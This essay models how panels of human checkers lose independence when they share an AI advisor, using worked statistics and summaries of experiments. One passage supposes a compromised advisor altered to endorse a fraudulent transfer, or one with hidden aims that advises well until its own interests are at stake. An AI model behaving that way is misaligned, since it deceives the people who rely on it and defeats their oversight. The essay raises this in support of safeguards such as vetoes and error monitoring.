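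When the advisor is right, each checker is right 85% of the time (always when following the advisor, and 70% of the time otherwise). When the advisor is wrong, each checker is right only 35% of the time. The advisor is right on nine questions out of ten, so each checker's overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But the majority's accuracy falls from 92.2% to 91.2%.

| Wrong majority decisions per 1,000 questions | Without advice | With advice |
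|---|---|---|
| On the 900 questions the advisor gets right | 70.4 | 2.4 |
| On the 100 questions the advisor gets wrong | 7.8 | 85.1 |
| Total | 78.2 | 87.5 |

The advice prevents 68 mistakes and causes 77. Eleven checkers with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would have reached 98.8%, so correlation has lowered the panel's accuracy by more than seven percentage points. The error correlation is only about 0.14, but it reduces the effective number of checkers from eleven to 4.6.

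If the advisor is right about 91.1% of the time, the majority is as accurate as it would be without it. A more accurate advisor improves the majority's accuracy, which reaches 98.9% when the advisor is right 99% of the time. However accurate the advisor is, though, consulting it removes most of the group's ability to catch its errors. The majority is right on only 14.9% of the questions that the advisor gets wrong, compared with 92.2% if nobody had consulted it.

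### How often people follow the advice

The result changes a good deal if checkers follow the advisor more or less than half the time.

| Chance that a checker follows the advisor | Each checker right | Majority right | Majority right when the advisor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 74% | 94.0% | 65.9% |
| 40% | 78% | 92.3% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 80% | 91.2% | 14.9% |
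| 90% | 88% | 90.0% | under 0.01% |
| 100% | 90% | 90.0% | 0% |

A little advice helps this panel because it corrects some individual mistakes and leaves enough people to outvote the advisor when it is wrong. Of the rates in the table, the majority is most accurate when checkers follow the advisor 20% of the time. But a checker who wants only to be right should follow it every time, since that raises individual accuracy to 90%. Each checker therefore has an incentive to follow the advisor more often than is best for the panel, a conflict similar to the one faced by the firms that adopted a shared hiring algorithm.

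In the experiment with arrays of faces, people switched 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. At that rate, the majority in this model would be right 93.1% of the time, slightly more often than without advice. The same switching rate did harm in the earlier example because that advisor was right only 80% of the time.

*When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, analyses a more general version in which people choose among any number of options and each copies the AI's choice with a fixed probability. Its guarantee for the group holds only if copying is rare enough that people remain most likely to choose the correct option even when the AI chooses a wrong one. For the eleven checkers, this limit is two sevenths, or about 29%. Above it, each checker is right less than half the time when the advisor is wrong, so adding people makes a wrong majority more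 likely in those cases. If half the checkers followed the advisor, a panel of a thousand would be right 90% of the time, as often as the advisor and less often than a panel of eleven.

In one example from Karge and colleagues, fifty people choose among three options, and each is 30 percentage points more likely to pick the correct option than either wrong one. The AI is right 80% of the time. If people copy it 5% of the time, the group's guaranteed minimum success rate rises from 78.9% to 82.7%. Karge and colleagues treat this as proof that the influence is beneficial, although a higher minimum does not prove that the actual rate rose. The exact figures for eleven checkers do show the same benefit from light use.

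This assumes that the questions the advisor gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest. If checkers are instead right on only half of those questions and on about 72% of the others, they are still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is then right 90.0% of the time without advice and 90.2% when half of the checkers follow the advisor, so the advice no longer does harm on average. Before deciding whether to provide an advisor, an institution therefore needs to know how well its checkers do without advice on the cases the advisor gets wrong.

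### Routine cases and irreversible ones

For routine decisions, average accuracy is the right figure to use. An office that handles thousands of small claims can reopen a case or refund a payment, so it cares about the total cost of its mistakes. A panel that is right 91.2% of the time instead of 92.2% might be acceptable if the advice also saves time, and an advisor that is right 95% of the time would raise the panel's accuracy to 95.5%.

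The average is a poor guide when one mistake could outweigh all the others. When a panel must decide whether to delete a national archive or release a dangerous pathogen's genetic sequence, it matters most whether the panel would refuse if the advisor wrongly endorsed the step. In the model, the majority would refuse in 14.9% of such cases.

The average is even less useful if someone may have compromised the advisor. An advisor that is wrong on 10% of ordinary test cases could be wrong on exactly the case an attacker chooses. An attacker who had altered the advisor to endorse a single fraudulent transfer would get that transfer past the majority 85% of the time, however good the advisor's record on other transfers. The same holds for an advisor with hidden aims, if it gives good advice until a decision affects those aims.

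An attack would also lower the average if it affected enough cases. If the advisor were wrong 20% of the time instead of 10%, the majority's accuracy would drop from 91.2% to 82.8%, while a panel without an advisor would stay at 92.2%. Checkers might notice the drop and stop following the advice, but they would need a way to find out which decisions had been wrong.

### Giving every checker a veto

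A veto makes much better use of the few people who still disagree with the advisor. Suppose the panel is deciding whether to approve proposals, any one of the eleven checkers can block a proposal, and each checker is as likely to misjudge a bad proposal as a sound one.

| Rule, and chance that a checker follows the advisor | Bad proposals blocked when the advisor approves them | All bad proposals blocked | Sound proposals blocked |
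|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 50% | 14.9% | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| Veto, 50% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| Majority, 90% | under 0.01% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Veto, 90% | 55.0% | 95.5% | 35.6% |

When checkers follow the advisor 90% of the time, each has a 7% chance of judging alone and objecting to a bad proposal that the advisor approved. With eleven checkers, a majority vote would block only about one in 25,000 such proposals, but at least one checker would object to 55% of them.

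The veto's drawback is needless objections. With 90% following the advisor, a veto blocks more than a third of sound proposals. With no advisor, it would block 98%, because at least one of eleven fallible people nearly always objects to something. The shared advisor makes the veto usable by reducing false alarms, but it also prevents some valid objections.

The false alarms matter more when bad proposals are rarer. If one proposal in a hundred is bad and checkers follow the advisor 90% of the time, a veto blocks about 254 more sound proposals out of 1,000 than a majority vote would, and stops 0.55 more bad ones. That is about 460 extra needless objections for each extra bad proposal stopped. An institution should accept this if letting a bad proposal through does more than 460 times as much harm as a needless objection, which seems unlikely for expense claims but plausible for a step that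 could kill people.

An institution can improve the tradeoff by having an objection trigger a fresh look at the proposal instead of outright rejection, so that a false alarm wastes only some time. Requiring two objections is another option, but it gives up much of the protection. With 90% following, this rule blocks just under 14% of sound proposals, but it stops only 18% of the bad ones that the advisor approved.

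### Individual gains and group losses in experiments

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied the same tradeoff with a mathematical model, experiments and simulated crowds. In the experiments, people who received AI advice became more accurate, but their answers grew more similar and they lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that an AI does not. The title compares them to the Borg, cyborgs in *Star Trek* who each perform well but have no individuality.

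In the eleven-checker model, the counterpart to unique human knowledge is the share of questions that a checker gets right and the advisor gets wrong. This share falls from 7% to 3.5% when checkers follow the advisor half the time. The loss of 3.5 percentage points hardly matters to a single checker, who gains 13.5 points on other questions, but the panel had been relying on those correct answers to outvote the advisor.

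Fügener and colleagues then combined the experimental answers into simulated crowds, and the crowds with AI assistance were "far less effective" than those without it. The simulations pooled separate answers, so they don't cover groups whose members talk before deciding and might talk one another into or out of a mistake.

Group size also matters. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) cites the same research to show that smaller groups benefit from AI while larger ones may do worse. The eleven-checker model shows the same pattern when we vary the number of checkers and let each follow the advisor half the time.

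| Number of checkers | Majority right without advice | Majority right with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 90.0% |

A panel of three judges or reviewers gains little accuracy from pooling independent judgments, so it has little to lose by sharing an advisor, and this advisor is much more accurate than the panel was on its own. Only a considerably worse advisor would harm so small a panel on average. However, the panel can still lose most of its ability to catch the advisor's errors, which falls from 78% to 28%.

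Field evidence doesn't yet confirm that larger groups lose from sharing an advisor. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with teams of child-protection workers, found that larger teams seemed, if anything, to benefit more from an algorithm, although the differences could have been due to chance. On some measures, larger teams that used the algorithm also made greater gains in equity. These workers discussed cases and decided jointly, whereas the checkers in the model vote separately. The discussions seem to have encouraged teams to keep using the algorithm.

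The AI in these studies was much more limited than today's models. Red Sky Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Made Me Write this…*, a repost of a *Forbes* article, describes the task as identifying a dog's breed from an image. In a related study, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people could classify each item themselves or leave it to the AI. Such a classifier only assigns a label, so, like a court's risk score, it may influence people less than a chatbot would. Current models are also likely to be right more often on many tasks. The size of the 2021 effect is therefore not a reliable estimate for present-day panels, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of AI.

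Fügener and colleagues suggest adapting the advice to each person, which worked well in their tests for both individuals and crowds. As Discovery at Carlson's *Smarts, Artificial and Human* explains, the system observes how a person decides, then sets a level of advice that improves joint performance without removing what that person does differently. Purdue University's *Beware the Borgs* (2025) reports that Alok Gupta, one of the researchers, has also argued that people should keep the final say in high-stakes decisions. That is probably wise, but it isn't enough to protect a panel. All eleven checkers in the model have the final say on their own votes, and their majority still repeats most of the advisor's errors.

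### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A checker can also protect a panel by saying "I don't know", which adds no error to the vote and warns the others that the case is difficult. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to say it (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

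Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always invented an answer. The researchers wanted bad advice because following good advice is sensible and would reveal little about whether people were giving up their own judgment. The figures below show how often people withheld an answer.

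| How people got the advice | Participants | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, from a live model | 314 | 36% | 6% | | |
| On request, from recorded answers | 310 | 44% | 3% | | |
| On request, with a confidence rating after each question | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| On request, with reminders of the stakes | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
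| Automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In every experiment, access to AI nearly ended people's willingness to withhold an answer. Where money was at stake, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining. In the first experiment with stakes, the results imply an average loss of about six cents per question for people with AI and one cent for people without it. When money was at stake, people with AI asked for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and got more answers right, but they still withheld far fewer answers than people without AI.

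Across the conditions without stakes, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI only 9.2%, although they attempted many more. Some people with AI must therefore have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an advisor's opinion, a stubbornness that usually protects independent judgment.

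If the advice was never right, a fall from 27.5% to 9.2% means about two thirds of the correct answers disappeared. Eleven checkers who followed their advisor that often would outvote it on only 2.5% of its errors. Losing "I don't know" answers would also remove a warning. In the second experiment, participants withheld 44% of answers without AI and 3% with it. If three checkers withheld answers independently at those rates, at least one would do so 82% of the time without AI and 9% of the time with it.

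These rates probably exaggerate what would happen on a professional panel. Participants had no evidence to check the advice against, whereas a reviewer has the manuscript and a judge has the case file. Few participants had reason to know the answers to questions such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The stakes were also small, and nobody's reputation depended on the answers. But the experiments don't show what people do when an AI is usually right. Checkers who have seen an advisor succeed many times might be even less inclined to hold back on the next case, or they might have learned where it fails.

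In the last experiment, people withheld equally few answers whether the advice appeared automatically or they had to ask for it, so a panel's independence may depend on its software's default settings as well as on its members' choices.

### Why unanimity can be weak evidence

Checkers who follow the same advisor and seldom admit doubt will often be unanimous, but their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems, as with the jurors who privately asked the same AI model. In the eleven-checker model, advice makes unanimity both common and unreliable.

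| Chance that a checker follows the advisor | How often all eleven agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1 time in 11,000 |
| 50% | 15% | 1 time in 170 |
| 90% | 69% | 1 time in 15 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 time in 10 |

Each additional checker who agrees multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 2.33 if checkers judge alone, but by only about 1.04 if they follow the advisor 90% of the time.

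In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed that under some conditions more agreement should make us less confident. One of their examples is a police line-up. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that half of all suspects are guilty, and that the line-up is occasionally biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous. Each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Their formula gives the following chances that a suspect picked by every witness is guilty.

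| Witnesses, all in agreement | No line-up is biased | 1 in 10,000 is biased | 1 in 100 is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 54.0% | 50.0% |

Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Human memory is poor, so all ten witnesses will identify a guilty suspect in only about one in 700 properly run line-ups. In a biased line-up, all ten will identify the suspect more than a third of the time. A long run of agreement therefore suggests that the line-up was biased, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make the court 95% certain of guilt.

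Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that sat with 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom every judge voted to condemn. Their calculations suggest the rule had a sound statistical basis, though they note the judges would have talked to one another and so were not fully independent.

In the line-up, near-perfect agreement is rare unless the procedure has failed. Panels with a shared advisor are usually different. When checkers follow the advisor 90% of the time, they often agree even if everything is working, so unanimity is not a sign of failure. A lone dissent is a warning, because when ten of the eleven checkers agree and one objects, the ten are wrong 14.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% when all eleven agree. An institution that copied the Sanhedrin and distrusted only unanimous panels would be making a mistake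 here.

The line-up is a better comparison if checkers normally work alone and often disagree, but a faulty or compromised advisor occasionally persuades nearly all of them. In that case, a sudden run of unanimous approvals from a panel that used to disagree would be a good reason to check the advisor.

People are not good at making these allowances by themselves. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated evidence as if it were independent. They suggest detecting the problem by comparing how often advisors disagree with how often they would if their errors were unrelated. The same check would work for human panels. Eleven independent checkers who are each right 88% of the time should all agree on about 25% of questions. If they all agree on 69%, as in the model with 90% following, they are probably sharing errors. Easy questions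 also produce agreement, though, so an institution would have to allow for them first.

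## Ways to use AI advice and keep judgments independent

An institution can reduce the errors its checkers share without banning AI. Wan and Kalman (2025) suggest in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* that AI reduces variety because everyone receives the same help in the same way, not because of any inherent limit of the technology. On this view, checkers' independence depends on when they see advice, whether they all see the same advice, and whether some of them see none. Institutions can control all three, but every option has drawbacks, and some protect independence less than they seem to.

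### Judge first, then compare

A checker who records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can't simply copy it. But if the two differ, the checker must still decide which to trust, and people are bad at telling good advice from bad. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a procedure that spares them this decision, called the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
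2. The AI judges the same case without seeing the person's answer.
3. If the two agree, the institution accepts their answer.
4. If they disagree, another person judges the case and breaks the tie.

This amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the institution skips the last vote when that vote could not change the result.

Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and all their errors are unrelated. The table compares the tree with two panels of three from the earlier model.

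| Procedure | Right overall | Right when the AI is wrong | People needed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people vote without AI | 78.4% | 78.4% | 3 |
| Three people vote, each following the AI half the time | 87.4% | 28% | 3 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 86.8% | 49% | 1.34 on average |

The tree is almost as accurate as the advised panel, corrects more of the AI's mistakes, and uses fewer than half as many people.

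Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they took every pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared these results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

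Explaining the AI's advice seldom made it work as well as the tree. The tree did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as well in two, and worse in three. In all three of those, people were trying to spot fake hotel reviews. On that task, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the tiebreakers were practically guessing.

The tree's advantage came entirely from cases where the AI was right. The figures below cover cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

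| Initial disagreement | Share of all cases | Tree ends up right | Advised person ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| Person right, AI wrong | 13% | 47% | 80% |

Advised people mostly stuck to their own answers, which protected them from bad advice but also led them to ignore a lot of good advice. In the tree, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answers less than half the time. The tree still did better because the AI was right in most disagreements. At these rates, the tree would do better whenever the AI was right in more than about 47% of disagreements.

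The cases that misled the AI also tended to mislead people. If people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, tiebreakers would have been right about equally often in both rows. Hiding the AI's answer prevents people from copying it but doesn't help them with cases that are hard for everyone.

These results were reconstructed from separate judgments, so the tiebreakers did not know that anyone disagreed. In a real office, someone who judged only disputed cases would know that a colleague and the AI had given different answers, and might guess which answer was the AI's. The office could prevent this by adding some undisputed cases to the tiebreaker's pile, though this would create more work.

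An earlier paper from the same group, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with a majority vote of three people. On six datasets, the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The tree can beat both the AI alone and the human majority only if people's decisions are not too closely correlated with the AI's, so someone who privately consults a similar model before judging would undermine it. In the example above, if both people secretly followed such a model half the time, the tree would correct only 12% of the AI's errors instead of 49%.

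The tree is also a poor choice for irreversible steps, because one mistaken person and a compromised AI could approve a step together. An institution could instead require the usual number of human approvals and allow the AI only to object. A faulty AI could then cause needless delays, but its approval could not replace a person's.

Larger panels can use the same principle. If the eleven checkers in the earlier model vote without advice, their majority agrees with the 90%-accurate advisor on 84% of questions. When they agree, the shared answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. On the 16% where they disagree, the majority is right only 57% of the time, so the panel should spend more time on those questions.

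### Panels of AI advisors

An institution could also show each checker several AI answers, hoping that disagreement among them will make people think. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant judged 50 cases of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Their first answers were right about 64% of the time, and each AI was right 70% of the time.

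With three AIs instead of one, average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Accuracy on reoffending did not differ significantly, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. How much the AIs agreed with one another mattered more than how many there were. The next table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority of a five-AI panel switched to its answer.

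| Task | All five AIs agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. People's accuracy still improved after they saw a four-to-one split. A three-to-two split did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and it reduced people's confidence.

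Dissent among the AIs also helped people keep correct answers. When three AIs were unanimously wrong about someone's income, people who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time. When one of the three AIs gave the right answer, they kept it 60% of the time. The figures were 42% and 75% for reoffending, and 32% and 65% for dating.

A dissenting AI can help only if the AIs on a panel sometimes disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba used *decision trees*, simple programs that classify cases through a series of questions, and chose a set that was equally accurate but gave varied answers. Chatbots from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them may be unanimous in the cases where a dissent would be most useful. Checkers who all see the same panel also share an advisor, even though it consists of several AIs.

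Disagreement among advisors can also alarm people without good reason. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often good panels look divided, which they define as having at least two advisors on each side. With twenty independent advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be correct, yet the panel looks divided on 61% of questions. If advisors are right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel will look divided more often than its majority is right. This happens with fourteen or more advisors at 70% accuracy and with six or more at 60%.

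A close vote should still lower a checker's confidence. When fourteen advisors are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Two advisors who agree with no one objecting are also right 84.5% of the time, because opposing votes cancel and an eight-to-six vote leaves a margin of two. However, if the advisors share errors, a large margin is weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

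Sasahara and colleagues recommend telling users how much disagreement to expect and testing different ways of presenting it. An institution could show every answer, show the vote with an estimate of its reliability, or give one combined answer with the full vote available on request. A combined answer is easier to use but could hide a danger that only one advisor reported, so they advise keeping any minority warning of a serious risk visible.

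### Different aids for different people

Checkers who use different sources may make errors that offset one another. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) reports experiments in which some people chose their own source of help and others received one at random. Atwell and Twyman call it "metawisdom" when a crowd does better with aids its members choose than with aids assigned at random.

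In one experiment, about 950 people predicted the US inflation figure for November 2021 shortly before its release. The aids were a central bank summary of the economy, a chart from a statistical model, and a breakdown of price trends for things like food and energy. In the other, about 1,300 people estimated the number of candies in a bowl. They could get the volumes of the bowl and the candies, a picture of a larger bowl holding a known number of candies, or a ruler for scale.

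| | No aid | One random aid | One chosen aid | Any number of chosen aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: average estimate (truth 6.8%) | 5.14% | 8.66% | 7.97% | 7.80% |
| Inflation: crowd's squared error | 2.75 | 3.47 | 1.38 | 1.01 |
| Candies: average estimate (truth 488) | 313 | 430 | 527 | 536 |
| Candies: crowd's squared error | 30,685 | 3,422 | 1,508 | 2,293 |

In both tasks, crowds that chose their aids did better than crowds given aids at random. In the inflation task, crowds given random aids did worse than crowds with no aid.

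When people could pick an aid, fewer than a fifth chose the best one, the central bank summary. Those who received it at random had a squared error of only 0.04 as a crowd. An institution that knew which aid was best would have done better to give it to everybody. The case for letting people choose is strongest when nobody knows in advance which aid is best.

Atwell and Twyman attribute the gain to the varied errors that come from using varied aids. But the identity for averages implies that the total variance of the estimates was lower among people who chose one aid than among those who received one at random (about 21.2 versus 31.5 for inflation, and about 52,800 versus 60,900 for candies). The crowd improved because individual errors fell by more than the variance did, and the estimates still varied enough for some errors to cancel.

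None of these aids was an AI model. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may differ much less than a formula and a picture do. An institution might do better to vary the evidence, for example by giving one analyst historical statistics, another the original documents, and a third an account of how similar cases developed.

Another way to vary the advice is to personalize it, which Fügener and colleagues did with some success in image classification. The evidence on language models is mixed. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) studied AI agents that made choices on people's behalf. Personalized agents chose more distinctively than the people themselves, but diversity fell slightly on one of two measures and did not change on the other.

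An advisor can also preserve differences between checkers by agreeing with everyone, but this can make its advice worse. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI more agreeable, it mentioned fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often on questions that had one. Useful personalization would supply what a particular checker lacks, so the system would have to learn what that person already knows and where they tend to err.

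### Personas and varied models

A cheaper option is to have one model play several characters. Wan and Kalman created ten *personas*, descriptions of imaginary people with different backgrounds and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write thirty story plots as each. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 100, plots by different personas averaged 82.9, compared with 87.4 for plots by the same persona. Plots from a single plain request, like the one in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, scored 91.0.

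Wan and Kalman then repeated that experiment with plots from the varied pool and analysed 97 stories. This time, stories written with AI help were no more alike than unaided ones. Stories whose writers could see one plot were significantly more varied in one analysis but not in a more conservative one. The study had only a 55% chance of detecting effects of the size it observed, so a larger trial might produce a different result.

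Personas seem to help much less with keeping judgments independent. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), a paper on AI systems modelled on medical diagnosis, measured error correlations between agents built on the same model. With one model, the correlation was 0.69 when the agents had the same persona and 0.65 when they had different ones. With another model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64. For five advisors, a fall from 0.69 to 0.65 raises the effective number of independent advisors from 1.3 to 1.4.

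*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) had a model play an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic, and the sceptic was the most independent of the three. The advocate's and expert's errors correlated at 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset. The sceptic's errors were much less like the advocate's on two of the harder datasets, where the correlation was 0.29 and 0.38, but very similar on two others. The system also took a majority vote before it considered the sceptic's veto, so the advocate and expert could decide the answer by making the same mistake, even when the sceptic was right.

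Personas can also create disagreement without much benefit. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025), AI agents sorted text into categories. Giving them different personas reduced immediate agreement for half of the models tested, but accuracy hardly improved. An institution that judged its panel by how much the agents disagreed would overestimate the benefit.

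The alternative is to choose models that fail differently. This is hard because a model can look different simply by being worse. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found that one measure of diversity tracked the models' average error rate almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. In three sets of tests, a majority vote of three models beat the strongest of the three in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of combinations.

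In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried a method that needs no answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and compared them using a compression program, like those that shrink computer files. Two responses that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then shuffled the characters in each response and repeated the comparison to remove similarity due only to length or common letters.

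In ten separate tests, pairs of models whose responses shared fewer patterns were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answers. Greater differences in meaning between responses were not linked to fewer shared errors once the researchers accounted for shared patterns. Under majority voting, panels of five models chosen for sharing fewer patterns gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable panels, a useful gain that still left most of the errors.

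Developers can also train a model to vary its answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called DARLING. During training, the model writes eight responses to each request, and another program groups those with the same meaning. Each response's reward is its quality score multiplied by a score for how many of the others differ from it. A response therefore earns nothing if all the others share its meaning or if its quality score is zero.

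In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave an average of 5.28 meaningfully different answers when researchers repeated a request. Standard training for quality reduced this to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49 and improved quality more than standard training did. When asked four times for one shop that sells leather wallets, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" every time. After DARLING training, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

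Those answers are more varied, but three of the four praise the shop's photographs. Similarly, reviewers could get different conclusions from a model and still apply the same criteria. DARLING rewards differences in meaning, but Tieman and Markou's results suggest that such differences alone do not prevent shared errors.

Varied answers can still help a panel when the model is uncertain. Suppose that a model gives a correct objection 40% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, five checkers will all receive the wrong objection. If its answers vary, there is a 92% chance that at least one checker will receive the correct one. This helps a panel that needs only one good objection, but a person who asks only once may get a worse answer.

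### Keeping some checkers away from AI

The most direct protection is to have some checkers work without AI. In the eleven-checker model, the advisor is right 90% of the time, and people who can consult it follow its advice half the time. The table shows what happens when some of the eleven can't consult it.

| Checkers without AI | Majority right | Majority right when the advisor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
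| 0 | 91.2% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 35% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 53% |
| 8 | 94.3% | 78% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 92.2% |

A panel where only some checkers have access to the AI advisor can be more accurate than one where everybody or nobody does. If eight of eleven checkers work alone, the panel keeps most of its ability to overrule the advisor and still benefits from the advice the other three receive. The best mix depends on how accurate the advisor is and how readily people follow it. The unaided checkers may take longer, and they miss any gain in individual accuracy from the advice.

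This protection depends on people obeying the rule. If the eight broke it at the 22.5% rate that reviewers admitted to under ICML's ban, the panel would overrule a wrong advisor 63% of the time instead of 78%. The protection also depends on the unaided checkers voting before they talk to the others, because otherwise they may pick up the AI's answer second-hand.

Checking whether people complied requires *exposure records*, which log the information each person received before judging. Records of who said what, and when, are not enough. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026), a simulation study of organizations that combine people and AI agents, points out that the time of a published review does not show what its writer had read. An institution that supplies its own AI tool can log every request the tool receives about a case, but not what people ask on their own phones.

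Several partial checks could help fill this gap. For a few important decisions, checkers could record their first judgment in a supervised room. For routine work, an institution could mix in cases with known answers on which popular models make an unusual mistake. If supposedly unaided checkers make that mistake more often than people who worked under supervision, some of them are probably using AI. This would indicate how common rule-breaking is without proving that any particular person broke the rules. An institution could also run anonymous surveys, which people are more likely to answer honestly if their answers can't lead to punishment.

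### Measuring shared errors

Any of these procedures could fail unnoticed, so an institution should measure error correlation directly. It needs cases with answers that later became clear, or test cases with planted faults, and each checker must judge them separately. If two checkers are each wrong on a share *e* of yes-or-no cases, then:

*error correlation = (share of cases both get wrong − e²) / (e − e²)*

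Suppose two checkers are each wrong on 20% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4% of cases. If both are wrong on 10%, the correlation between their errors is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80), or about 0.38. Three checkers with that correlation between each pair are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

Some of this correlation comes from hard cases, so the institution also needs to measure the correlation among people who judge the same cases without AI. If it is 0.20 for them and 0.38 for checkers with AI, and the institution assigned people to the two groups at random, the advisor probably accounts for the difference.

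The measurement requires many cases. The margin of error for one pair of checkers is roughly ±0.2 with 100 cases and still ±0.1 with 400. Averaging over many pairs reduces the error. Small panels could also pool their results with similar panels elsewhere, since a three-judge court would otherwise wait years for a useful answer.

Wang's simulations show why the institution should also vary what people see. In one case, the public records look identical whether two reviewers agree because they share errors or because one copies the other. Hiding each review from the other reviewer stops copying but leaves shared errors in place. An institution could apply the same test to AI advice by withholding it on a random sample of cases. If the correlation between people's errors drops on those cases, they had been taking their errors from the advisor. If it stays the same, the cause is more likely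 to be difficult cases, common training or lasting habits from using AI.

For many decisions, the right answer is never known, but an institution can still count how often its checkers disagree. If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least one should disagree with the others on 48% of yes-or-no questions. Sasahara and colleagues call it a "dissent deficit" when checkers disagree less often than expected. A deficit is evidence of shared errors only after allowing for easy questions and differences in skill, and they warn that its size is not yet a measure of how strongly the checkers' errors are linked.

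Monitoring can also cost more than it saves. In some of Wang's simulations, extra observations reduced decision errors but cost more than the improvement was worth. An office handling small claims might therefore test a sample of its checkers once a year and whenever its AI supplier releases a new model. A panel that approves irreversible steps has reason to test every member much more often, using planted faults that the advisor has wrongly approved.
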